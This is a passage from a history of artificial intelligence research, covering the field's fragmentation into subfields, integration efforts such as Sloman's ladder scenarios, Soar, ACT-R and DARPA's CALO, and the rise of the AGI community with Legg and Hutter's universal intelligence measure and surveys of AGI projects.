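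Cohen doubted that shared benchmarks would solve the field's problems, at a time when DARPA was extending them to more of its programmes. He accepted that they gave researchers common standards, but he thought researchers ran too few experiments mainly because they had too few hypotheses, and that more benchmarks would produce more demonstrations. He also wanted results to hold up across laboratories and systems, which a single common test can't establish.

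Cohen's evidence for the later hypotheses is weaker than for the first. One person read all the papers, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified them the same way. There were only eight mixed papers, and they were ahead of both other groups only in making predictions and following up results. Good researchers may also have been more likely to combine methods. Cohen described the support for the causal claim as indirect.

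He also believed that if AI was dividing, this was "less because we study different subjects than because we have different methods". The counts show a division of method, but only among people who still sent papers to a general conference. They leave out anyone who published only in vision or robotics, so they don't settle whether he was right. The two divisions may well have reinforced each other, because a theorist in planning and a builder of robots differed in both subject and method.

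McCorduck put more weight on the division by subject. In the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, she described the "rough shattering" of AI into subfields such as vision, natural language, decision theory, genetic algorithms and robotics, which had then split into smaller ones. She wrote that their members would hardly have anything to say to each other. Nilsson, Aaron Sloman and Ronald Brachman made similar complaints. "Shattering" describes planning and robotics well, since researchers had once combined them in the robot Shakey. It describes language research less well, because much of that had grown up around translation and had never been part of the original research programme.

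## Calls to put the parts back together, 1995 to 2019

Between 1995 and 2019, several senior researchers argued that AI should recombine its subfields. They included Nils Nilsson, who had directed work on the robot Shakey; Aaron Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham who had moved into AI; Ronald Brachman, a knowledge representation specialist who from 2002 to 2005 directed the DARPA office that funded much American AI research; and Wolfgang Bibel, who worked on automated theorem proving in Germany. They disagreed about what harm the division had done, and so about how to remedy it.

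### Nilsson on machines that can be taught

In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described how AI had moved from programs with general problem-solving ability to "performance programs", which were competent in one narrow area. He thought the field was about to return to general programs, which he expected to use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. If he was right, the specialised work had not been wasted, but researchers still had to build the general programs.

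Ten years later, Nilsson proposed the "employment test" as an alternative to the best-known test of machine intelligence, Alan Turing's, in which a machine must pass for a person in typed conversation. Under Nilsson's proposal, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do measures their progress. His lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as more demanding than a robot earning a university degree.

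The test doesn't by itself favour general systems. If there are 1,000 occupations, engineers who write separate programs for 300 of them score 30%, the same as engineers with one system that has learned all 300. But the first group has to write a new program for each additional job, while the second only has to teach its existing system. Nilsson therefore argued for "educable" systems, which would start with extensive built-in abilities and learn particular jobs as people do.

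The talk abstract *Routes to the Summit*, written about fifty years after the field began, uses mountaineering to explain why so few people were working on general intelligence. The founders set up base camps with names such as "Neural Nets" and "Logical Methods". The climbing gear they developed, including methods for reasoning with probabilities, proved so useful that many climbers left for "green valleys" in biology, business and defence. In this account, the success of AI's methods drew people away from general intelligence as much as its failures did.

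Nilsson thought the remaining researchers, including the small group that held the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, were refocusing on general intelligence. But he had thought in 1995 that this shift was already beginning, and he now allowed that reaching the goal could take another fifty years or longer.

### Sloman's ladder

Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, gave several causes for the fragmentation. Researchers could barely keep up with their own area. Most had come to AI from another discipline and had to learn it quickly, which often meant reading only what their supervisor read. When extravagant predictions failed, people repeatedly blamed the tools and moved to new ones, such as neural networks or simulated evolution, and each new fashion left another faction ignorant of the rest. Jones's burden of knowledge explains the narrow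 reading well enough, but it doesn't explain why researchers kept switching tools.

Sloman doubted that work from the separate subfields would ever fit together in a human-like system. He proposed that researchers work backwards from a detailed description of something a future robot should do. They would ask what the robot would have to be able to do first, and repeat the question until they reached steps they could attempt. People who disagreed about methods could still agree that the steps were worth achieving.

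At a meeting in November 2002, DARPA's director, Tony Tether, asked for metrics of progress towards cognitive systems. Sloman thought that any single number would mislead. In *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, he suggested using scenarios instead, written as short film scripts about a robot with some of the abilities of a child between two and five. In one series, the robot's goal is to get a box from a high shelf.

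Take as the distant goal a scene in which the robot sees another child about to climb a ladder with loose rungs, and warns the child. To do that, the robot has to notice that the rungs are loose, foresee the fall, know that people dislike being hurt, and say something useful in time. Sloman left it to his readers to work out which abilities each scene requires. One way of arranging some of his scenes is this:

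| Milestone | What the robot does | Builds on | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Climbs a ladder that is already in place, takes the box and climbs down | – | Seeing, balancing and gripping together |
| B | Finds the box out of reach, climbs down and moves the ladder | A | Noticing a failure and changing the plan |
| C | When asked why it is climbing, answers "To get the box" | A | Giving its own reasons |
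| D | Makes a ladder from rails, rungs and a mallet, then fetches the box | A | Using tools and assembling parts |
| E | Makes a ladder with loose rungs and refuses to climb it | D | Predicting an accident from how parts fit |
| F | Explains the refusal and suggests nails or glue | C, E | Putting a physical prediction into words |
| G | Warns another child who is about to climb | F | Understanding what someone else intends and feels |

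A milestone is therefore a performance that anyone can watch, with a known place among the others. The order is only partial, so one team could work on C while another worked on D, since neither depends on the other. F needs both, but a robot that talks well and builds well doesn't automatically reach it, because the part that talks must have access to the reason the part that builds stopped. F therefore tests integration, and an observer can check the result without knowing how the robot works.

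Sloman added conditions to make the scenes harder to fake. The robot had to handle a large set of scenes without its designers programming each one separately. Many scenes had a "meta-scenario", in which the robot explains what it did or what would have happened otherwise. At milestone C, for example, the robot should know why "To get to the top of the ladder" is an accurate but poor answer. He also wanted "negative scenarios" stating what a project would not attempt, so that nobody would expect too much.

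Sloman thought a full project using this method would need hundreds or thousands of scenes, and writing and judging them would take far longer than computing a benchmark score. Examiners would also have to keep inventing variations, because a team that knew the scenes in advance could prepare for them as it would for any benchmark.

Some of his ideas went into a European project that began in 2004. Its plan, CoSy (2004), said that robots could not improve by taking advice or give advice to others, and blamed this partly on the fragmentation of research. The team proposed a robot with some of the abilities of a child a few years old, and worked on one that could handle and discuss objects on a table top. In *Cognitive Systems* (Christensen, Sloman and colleagues, 2009), the book of the project's results, the scientific adviser Heinrich Bülthoff wrote that there was "still a long way" to go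 to reach the European Commission's objective of human-like performance.

### Brachman on what the parts lack

Sloman worried that the parts would not fit. Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, his presidential address to the AAAI, thought researchers might study every part and still miss intelligence altogether. His argument has four steps:

1. The components of an intelligent system are not intelligent in isolation.
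2. Intelligent behaviour comes from the way they work together.
3. A field divided by component has no place for studying how they work together.
4. The field could therefore make progress on every component and fail at its original aim.

The second step is the most important. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) illustrates it with someone assembling a wooden desk. To notice that a drawer is going in upside down, the person needs to see the drawer and know what drawers are for. The person also has to connect words with the boards on the floor to follow the printed instructions, so better eyesight alone would not help with either task.

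DARPA's Pilot's Associate was a 1980s project to build an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. The team at Lockheed had five expert systems, for tasks such as assessing the situation and planning tactics, and carefully engineered them to exchange messages. When the team first connected them, each followed its own strategy and the pilot got conflicting advice, because the systems lacked a common account of what the pilot was trying to do. The engineers then devised a "plan and goal graph", a shared record that related the pilot's intentions and actions to the plans of every system.

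Brachman's history is weaker than his argument, since he described AI as having been unified twenty-five years earlier, when language researchers already had their own association. His successor as AAAI president, Alan Mackworth, was more positive about the divisions. In *AI@50* (Mackworth 2006), published in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, he saw the field's struggles and debates as a sign of its health.

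AAAI responded to the concern with a special track at its 2006 conference for papers on how to combine components, described in *Integrated Intelligent Capabilities Special Track* (2006). The track gave people who worked on integration somewhere to publish, but it also made integration one more topic beside the others.

### One decision in Soar and ACT-R

Some researchers had been designing whole minds. Brachman, Gunning and Burke cite a survey that looked at more than 900 projects and catalogued 84 cognitive architectures. Two of the most influential, Soar and ACT-R, came from Carnegie Mellon University. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the early 1980s, and the psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R.

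Soar works in repeated decision cycles. Suppose it controls a robot that has to fetch a cup in a kitchen with two closed cupboards.

1. The sensors add facts to working memory, such as the positions of the cupboards.
2. Every rule whose conditions match these facts takes effect, and this continues until no rule has anything to add. Some rules propose actions, such as opening the left cupboard, and others say which action is preferable.
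3. A fixed procedure compares the preferences and selects one action.
4. Further rules carry out the action, and the cycle starts again.

If no rule favours either cupboard, Soar reaches an impasse. It then makes choosing a cupboard a new goal and works on it using the same cycle, perhaps by recalling where the cups were yesterday. Once it has an answer, it stores a new rule that links the situation to the answer, a process called chunking. The next time, it opens the left cupboard without reaching an impasse. The General Problem Solver also turned obstacles into new goals, but Soar stores the solutions for reuse.

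ACT-R has separate modules for vision, hand movements, memory for facts and the current goal. Each module can place one item at a time in a store called a buffer. About every 50 milliseconds, a central system compares the contents of the buffers with its rules and selects one. If several rules match, it normally selects the one that has been most useful in the past. That rule might then request a fact from the memory module, such as the location of the cups.

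The answer takes longer to arrive if the robot hasn't used the fact lately. ACT-R gives each fact a base-level activation,

*B* = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^(−*d*))

where *t*ⱼ is the time since the *j*th use and *d* is usually 0.5. If nothing else affects the fact, retrieval time is proportional to e^(−*B*). For a fact used once, 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1. A second use 4 seconds ago raises it to 0.6, so retrieval becomes six times as fast. Psychologists can compare such predictions with the time people take.

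In 1997, programs built on the Soar architecture flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise. The ACT-R architecture accounted for human timing and errors in many laboratory tasks, and Anderson's group used the theory behind it to design algebra-teaching software that many schools adopted.

Neither Soar nor ACT-R became the usual way of doing AI. People still had to write most of the initial knowledge, as they had for expert systems. Chunking made a robot quicker at what it could already work out, but didn't teach it to recognise a cup in a photograph. ACT-R's supporters also judged it largely by whether it behaved like a person, which mattered more to psychologists than to engineers. Designing a whole mind had itself become a specialism, and Doyle and colleagues (1996) placed integrated architectures under cognitive modelling, one of the ten areas of AI they listed.

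Using one kind of mechanism for everything also posed a difficulty. In *The St. Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, Minsky, Singh and Sloman (2004) noted that a program can tell skin from cloud in an image by adding up evidence from many pixels, none of which matters much on its own, whereas a single false step can ruin a logical proof. They wanted architectures that could bridge such different methods and choose between them.

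In 2006, a special issue of *AI Magazine* (Vol. 27, No. 2), edited by Nicholas Cassimatis, Erik Mueller and Patrick Winston, collected work on integration from several incompatible starting points. Richard Granger began with brain circuits, which he treated as a set of basic instructions. Pat Langley argued for cognitive architectures, using his own, ICARUS, as the example. Cassimatis proposed a small "cognitive substrate", on the theory that a machine able to reason well about a few basic matters such as time, space and cause could reuse that ability elsewhere, even in grammar. The issue showed that serious work on integration existed, but the contributors had no common task on which to compare their designs.

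John Sowa, a specialist in knowledge representation, had already called the results of integration disappointing in *Architectures for Intelligent Systems*. Commercial systems were special-purpose, and the more general ones hadn't got beyond clever demonstrations. The possible explanations he listed were that digital computers could not simulate human intelligence, that nobody had found the right architecture, or that no fixed architecture could be flexible enough. The projects of the time gave no way to tell which of the last two was right, because those architectures would have failed in either case.

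### CALO

The largest attempt to combine the subfields was DARPA's Personalized Assistant that Learns, which began in 2003, while Brachman ran the office. Its main project, CALO (Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organizes), was based at SRI International in California and involved more than 400 researchers from over 25 universities. They wanted an office assistant that would gather the papers for a meeting, transcribe the discussion, keep track of who had promised what, and draft slides. It was also meant to learn its user's habits as it worked.

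The programme had three tiers. Specialists did basic research on learning, language, perception, planning and knowledge representation. An integration team chose the best results, modified them and combined them into one assistant. A third group made versions for military commanders.

DARPA also tested the whole assistant each year, in a go/no-go test that measured how much its performance improved after a week of learning. Neither an excellent speech recogniser nor a large stock of preloaded facts would have been enough to pass. Brachman, Gunning and Burke think integration needs this kind of external pressure, because specialists left to themselves go back to their own questions. They admit that the work for the tests was often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive.

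Some members of the project used the full CALO every day, but the public got something smaller. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, made a lightweight version called CALO Express and a toolkit for combining services called Active Ontologies. The toolkit became the technical basis of Siri, the voice assistant that Apple bought in 2010. Brachman, Gunning and Burke write that the capabilities developed under DARPA went well beyond the commercial product. All three had run or supported DARPA's programmes, so they had reason to rate those capabilities highly, but they also describe earlier losses of the same kind. When DARPA's Command Post of the Future became an army system, the developers dropped its speech interface and most of its heavier knowledge-based parts.

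The CALO specialists had published their work on subjects that already had an audience in machine learning, such as conditional random fields, a statistical method for labelling sequences. The combined assistant had no similar community to continue the work after DARPA's funding ended.

DARPA's races for driverless vehicles were more successful. In 2004 no finalist got further than nine miles along a 142-mile desert course. Eighteen months later five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The winner, Stanford's Stanley, combined lasers, a camera, radar, machine learning and steering control, but it could only drive. Integration may well be necessary for general intelligence, as Brachman argued, but Stanley shows that it can also produce a better narrow system.

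### Was it too early?

Many specialists did not join in because a team that connects unreliable parts learns mostly that the parts are unreliable. DARPA's experience in the 1980s supports this view. Its Autonomous Land Vehicle drove cross-country in 1987 at up to 5 km an hour and completed about three-quarters of its test runs. The main difficulty was processing images accurately and quickly enough, which a better overall design would not have solved. The managers of DARPA's Pilot's Associate reported "many gaps in technology", and the project had no general method for reasoning about the geometry of an aircraft's manoeuvres. DARPA then spent about fifteen years on separate technologies. When it tried again to combine them, its desert races soon succeeded.

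One reply from supporters of integration was that the parts were now good enough to combine. In *AI Growing Up*, James Allen compared AI with aviation, where nobody could properly evaluate a design until the first aircraft got off the ground. He thought AI had just reached that point, with simple systems that worked on more than a few prepared examples. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, wrote that the field had a comprehensive toolbox, which made architecture and integration central. Bobrow (2005), in *AAAI*, wrote that AI's most important challenge was getting components to work together in larger systems.

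Sloman made the most specific forecast. In *The Architecture of Brain and Mind*, a 2004 proposal for a British "grand challenge" project, he argued that the time was right for such a project because biologists had learned so much about nerve cells and engineers so much about building software in layers. He thought a robot combining many kinds of human ability could exist in 15 to 20 years, though he didn't expect a complete artificial brain in the foreseeable future. The project did not produce such a robot.

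The other reply was that waiting would not produce the right parts. Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, held that researchers can best settle questions about particular mechanisms by working within an overall design. The ladder scenes show that a robot needs to know whether a rung is loose, but a vision researcher who works alone may perfect object naming and never try to detect this, because no benchmark requires it.

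The specialists were right that integration had to wait for better parts. The Autonomous Land Vehicle needed better vision and faster computers, and enthusiasm for integration would not have supplied either. But the Pilot's Associate shows that better parts are not always enough, because each of its five expert systems could have become more expert and still given advice that contradicted the others.

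### Bibel and the Human Brain Project

Sloman and Brachman were concerned with divisions inside AI. Bibel, in *On a Scientific Discipline (Once) Named AI* (2018), thought that the original subject had also spread into other disciplines. In his view, AI's founders had begun a third basic science alongside physics, which studies matter, and biology, which studies life. Its subject was everything to do with information, thought and mind. He had once proposed calling this science "Intellectics". By 2018 more than half a dozen disciplines shared the subject, including neuroscience, cognitive psychology and cognitive science.

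Bibel argued that AI and neighbouring disciplines such as cognitive science had divided one subject because of the history of their communities, whereas chemistry and physics are separate for good reasons. He blamed cognitive science's departure from AI on AI's focus on applications during the 1980s boom. Because of the division, researchers duplicated one another's work or lacked knowledge that a neighbouring discipline already had.

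His main example was the Human Brain Project, a European effort costing about €1 billion to simulate the brain on computers. According to Bibel, none of its twelve subprojects mentioned AI and no leading AI researchers took part. He thought this limited the project from the outset. Someone who recorded every movement of bits inside a computer, but never saw the program, couldn't tell from the record that the machine was, say, looking for a proof. A simulated brain presents the same problem, and Bibel wanted AI researchers to work out how to recover the "program" from the simulation.

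The example is less one-sided than he made it. The project included work on robots and on computers modelled on nerve cells, so it had some connection to fields near AI. The committee behind Sloman's grand challenge had also backed the plan, according to UK Computing Research Grand Challenges' *Architecture of Brain and Mind*. Bibel also quotes one of his referees, who thought neuroscientists would welcome it as a breakthrough if AI researchers could show how to extract programs from brain simulations. Nobody had shown how, and a shared discipline would not have supplied a method, though it might have brought more people to the problem.

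Bibel did not expect the other disciplines to give the subject back. He suggested bringing the relevant parts of each together in a common field, with its own conference and university courses. He also saw division within AI, where specialists in neural networks and in logical reasoning rarely worked together. He suggested a theorem prover as a joint project. A neural network would suggest which earlier result to try, much as a mathematician's gut feeling does, and logic would handle the steps of the proof.

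### The 2019 roadmap

The call for integration became semi-official in the United States the following year. The Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists plan research, held three workshops with the AAAI's support. Its twenty-year plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, made integrated intelligence one of three priorities.

One of its imagined scenes takes place in 2036, at a small manufacturer whose AI adviser reads about unrest in the Indonesian province of Riau. None of the company's suppliers is in Indonesia. But the adviser works out that the government may move security forces to Riau, leaving fewer to patrol the Strait of Malacca, and that piracy may then increase and delay shipments. The managers arrange other routes. To foresee the possible delay, the system has to understand a news story and combine it with geography, politics and the company's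 own records.

The plan required three kinds of research. Researchers would develop a "science of integration" to predict how reliable a combined system would be. They would find ways to adapt a general system to a particular person or company without damaging its existing knowledge. And they would build large open collections of knowledge.

The roadmap set goals for 2040 and included an unusually frank list of unanswered questions. Researchers could build individual abilities but had no theory of how to combine them. They didn't know how symbols, statistics and neural networks should share information, or how far goals rather than incoming data should control a system. The roadmap also left open whether an integrated system should consist of separate modules or be "homogenous", with no modules. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, had argued a few months earlier that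 general methods which exploit more computing power would beat designs based on human ideas about how minds work.

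## The few who worked on general intelligence, and why they were few, 1997 to 2018

While Nilsson, Sloman and Brachman tried to persuade the whole field to change direction, a smaller group built its own community to pursue the old aim of general intelligence under a new name.

### The term AGI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant systems that could replace human brains in running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, whether or not they were conscious or resembled a brain. He warned that such systems would change war far more than the Pentagon expected.

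The people who made the term common had not heard of his paper. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to human-level AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he knew the title was too controversial, presumably because it implied that other people's AI was not real. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but IBM dates it to 2007.

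Another candidate was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used. Goertzel disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to insult the people who built existing systems. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel admitted that "general" was imperfect too, since no real system will ever be totally general. Goldfeder and colleagues later raised much the same objection. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term "artificial general intelligence" became popular among computer scientists who were frustrated with the direction of their field.

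The group held its first conference in 2008, at the University of Memphis, and later had a society, a journal and an annual meeting. Researchers on "biologically inspired cognitive architectures" had similar interests but, as Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) note in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, they had their own society, journal and conference series. Research on general intelligence now had most of what makes a subfield, but it had no standard problems, and researchers didn't agree on how to recognise progress.

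### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Marcus Hutter, a specialist in the mathematics of learning, tried to define intelligence in a way that would apply to any machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts, took their common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula.

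In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. Like animal trainers, they used rewards because the one being tested may not understand an explanation of the task.

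The measure is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- *μ* is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose rules a computer can calculate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
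- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(*π*), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. In the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. But the rule 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, and its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it comes from the simpler rule.

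Legg and Hutter applied the measure to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and can do nothing in the others, so its universal intelligence is very low. Suppose there were only three environments: a coin game that takes 5 bits to describe, another simple game that takes 6, and chess, which takes 20. A perfect chess player that fails at the other two scores 2^(−20), about one in a million. A crude learner that gets half the reward in each simple game and none in chess scores about 0.023, roughly 25,000 times as much.

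The formula also gives higher scores to agents that plan ahead. In a game based on a playground slide, the agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a larger reward for sliding down. Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two turns. A program that considers only the next reward will usually stay at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, would get the highest possible score. It takes every computable environment into account each time it acts, so no computer could run it.

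### Why it could not serve as a benchmark

Legg and Hutter wrote that they were offering a definition, "not a practical test". Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. A tester who has a 100-bit program for some environment can't generally rule out a 90-bit program that does the same thing, which would multiply the environment's weight by 1,024. A tester could also try an agent in only a finite sample of the environments.

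The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for any reasonable choice of language. A few bits hardly matter for a program a million bits long, but they can matter a good deal for the simplest environments, which get most of the weight.

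Others object to the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is serious for anyone using the measure to choose between machines, because a robot's owner cares how well it performs in her kitchen, regardless of how long a program describing the kitchen would be.

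Legg and Hutter suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in his C-Test, which asks for missing letters in a series. The series a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m, has a complexity of 9, and harder series have higher numbers. The test gave sensible results with people. But it only requires people to spot patterns, not to act, so Legg and Hutter thought it left out much of intelligence. Four years later, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) still found that building a practical test was "not straightforward", though they produced a prototype and used it to compare several programs.

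### The 2009 roadmap workshop

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to agree on a route to human-level intelligence, but found that they agreed on neither a starting point nor a destination. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes what they did instead. Twelve participants wrote it, including Goertzel and John Sowa, who had earlier called the results of integration disappointing.

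"Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" presented a map of the goal but no particular route to it. One axis followed the stages of childhood described by the psychologist Jean Piaget, from an infant's grasping and crawling to a teenager's abstract reasoning. The other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from the people and culture around them. The far corner was full human-level intelligence, for which the paper used Nilsson's job test.

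They then placed scenarios on the landscape as milestones. In one, a program would learn to play video games that its designers had never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controls, with the game's score as its reward. In others, a robot would attend preschool, or a program would work through a school reading course and take the children's tests. They also included a demanding version of Wozniak's coffee test, in which the robot would have to explain itself at the door, follow a gesture towards the right cupboard, and respond properly if it had knocked at the wrong house.

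To stop people from choosing only tasks that suited their own programs, the group listed 14 areas of ability, including memory, planning, emotion and social interaction. Each scenario would need tasks from all 14. One task for a virtual preschool tests whether a program can keep track of what someone else believes. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the program has to identify where Sam thinks the ball is.

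The scenarios resemble Sloman's ladder scenes, but Sloman had wanted researchers to work out which steps depended on which, while Adams and colleagues deliberately left the abilities unordered. Roboticists in the group expected to start with sight and movement and add language later, those who used logic expected to do the reverse, and any fixed order would have favoured one side. The group also allowed researchers to replace unsolved parts, such as vision, with a simplified version or even a hidden human helper. This let them study reasoning without waiting for machine vision to improve, but it postponed much of the integration problem.

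Adams and colleagues admitted that human intelligence is too varied for a complete and detailed measure to be practical. Legg and Hutter's formula would not settle the matter even if everybody accepted it, because human abilities are suited to the kinds of environment people grow up in, and nobody knew how to describe those mathematically. Legg and Hutter had been unsure how well a person would score.

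Adams and colleagues offered a rough guide. A system that did well on tasks from half of the areas, in several scenarios, would represent very substantial progress, and one that managed 90% would be close to the goal. They knew that a team could cheat by writing a separate program for every task and a switch to choose between them. Legg and Hutter had made the same point about intelligence tests, on which a bundle of special-purpose programs might get a respectable score and be nearly useless for anything else. Including tasks that require learning makes such cheating harder, though enough separate programs might still pass a published list of tasks.

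### Counting the projects

Baum made the first systematic count of AGI projects in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), which tried to list every active project in the world and found 45. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the count in 2020, adding searches of a business database and a software-sharing site, as well as suggestions from readers. They also recounted the projects active in 2017.

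| | 2017, first count | 2017, second count | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |

Of the 70 projects from 2017, 57 were still active three years later, and there were 15 new ones, so most of the apparent growth came from better searching.

To qualify, a project had to describe its goal as AGI or be trying to build something that people regard as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. Whole-brain simulations counted. A project was "active" if it had shown any activity, even a blog post, in the previous three years, so one that had publicly closed in 2019 still counted for 2020. The researchers used published information and searched mostly in English, so they treated their totals as minimums.

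Fitzgerald and colleagues' most important rule excluded projects that worked only on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and related techniques, unless they openly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such projects to survey, and they would have far outnumbered the rest. But under this rule, two laboratories could do the same work and only one would count, because only one said it was trying to build AGI. The totals are therefore a better guide to how many groups professed the aim than to how much research contributed to it.

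Few people worked on general intelligence. The largest AGI projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, so the number of projects doesn't show how many people worked on them. But if the 70 projects had employed an average of 20 people each, their combined staff would have been about a sixth of the roughly 8,000 people who attended a single machine learning conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, in 2017. Two of the four largest projects in 2020, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were simulating brains.

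### Why there were so few

Failed predictions had made the subject embarrassing for later researchers. In 1965 Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Goertzel's decision to drop "Real AI" as a title shows that he expected trouble. When Legg and Hutter presented their measure at conferences, the most common criticism was that it was obviously wrong, and the second most common was that everybody already knew it. One of the two followed a critic out of the building and down the street asking for an explanation, but never got one. They also wrote that most listeners were sceptical at first but generally enthusiastic by the end.

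The stigma can't have been equally strong everywhere. Brachman defended the original aim as president of the AAAI, and the association's own magazine published Adams and colleagues' roadmap. Senior people could take such risks more easily than doctoral students. By 2020 the label had some commercial appeal. Fitzgerald and colleagues found so many ventures that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it that they listed them separately.

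The career risk of working between subfields is a more plausible obstacle. The AGI community's decision to start its own journal and conference fits this explanation, though hiring committees in the established subfields had little reason to value papers published there. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found fewer academic projects in 2020 than in 2017, and more in private companies. But universities had supported some work of this kind for decades. Soar and ACT-R were both still on the 2020 list, and military research agencies such as DARPA funded many of the academic projects. A proper test would compare how papers on general systems fared with how equally good papers on narrow ones did, and neither survey made this comparison.

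Adams and colleagues called the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results the "greatest impediment to progress". They wrote that there were nearly as many designs as researchers, and that almost every project with a robot or virtual body had built its own incompatible version, so nobody could repeat anyone else's experiment. Legg and Veness thought that researchers would lack reliable ways to measure progress toward general intelligence until they had a more precise definition of it.

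Tests that produce a score help a subfield grow, as DARPA's did for speech recognition. General intelligence had some tests of this kind. The C-Test was available by 2000, and in 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, on the theory that compressing text well requires predicting it, which takes knowledge of the world. Neither became a test that the whole AGI community used, partly because researchers who disagreed about what intelligence was had little reason to accept one another's tests.

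Many specialists thought the problem was too hard for the time being. Axios' *AI researchers are halting work on human-like machines* reported in 2018 that Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, believed researchers had, in the reporter's words, "largely halted" such work. Moore said, "We have pretty much stopped trying to mirror human thinking out of the box", and added that his colleagues were concentrating on engineering. His claim is narrower than the reporter's, since a machine could be general without thinking like a person, and Legg and Hutter's definition places no conditions on how an agent works inside.

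The wider version was wrong about the field as a whole, because more than four-fifths of the AGI projects active in 2017 were still going in 2020, but it probably captured the mood among specialists. According to Axios, doubts that existing methods could reach AGI were spreading, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had recently said that researchers needed to start over. In surveys from those years, AI researchers typically expected human-level machines to be several decades away. Someone who believes that can reasonably work on something else first, but it doesn't follow that nobody should start, since people do spend careers on problems they don't expect to see solved.

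Most researchers were drawn elsewhere because narrow work was so rewarding. The applications Nilsson called "green valleys", which had tempted researchers away from general intelligence, were more attractive than ever. Moore expected big advances from improving existing technology, such as speech recognition, even without another breakthrough. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Adams and colleagues pointed out that using it for insurance or call centres would take a good deal of reprogramming, but a company with many engineers could afford that for each profitable use. Deep learning also attracted so many projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues could not list them.

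This last explanation fits the evidence best. It explains why AI as a whole grew quickly while work on general intelligence did not, which stigma about AI's past promises would not explain. The belief that AGI was far off would have reinforced it, because quick and certain results become more attractive when a long project is less likely to succeed.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Two organisations avoided some of these obstacles by paying for the work themselves. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Private investors funded the company until Google bought it in 2014.

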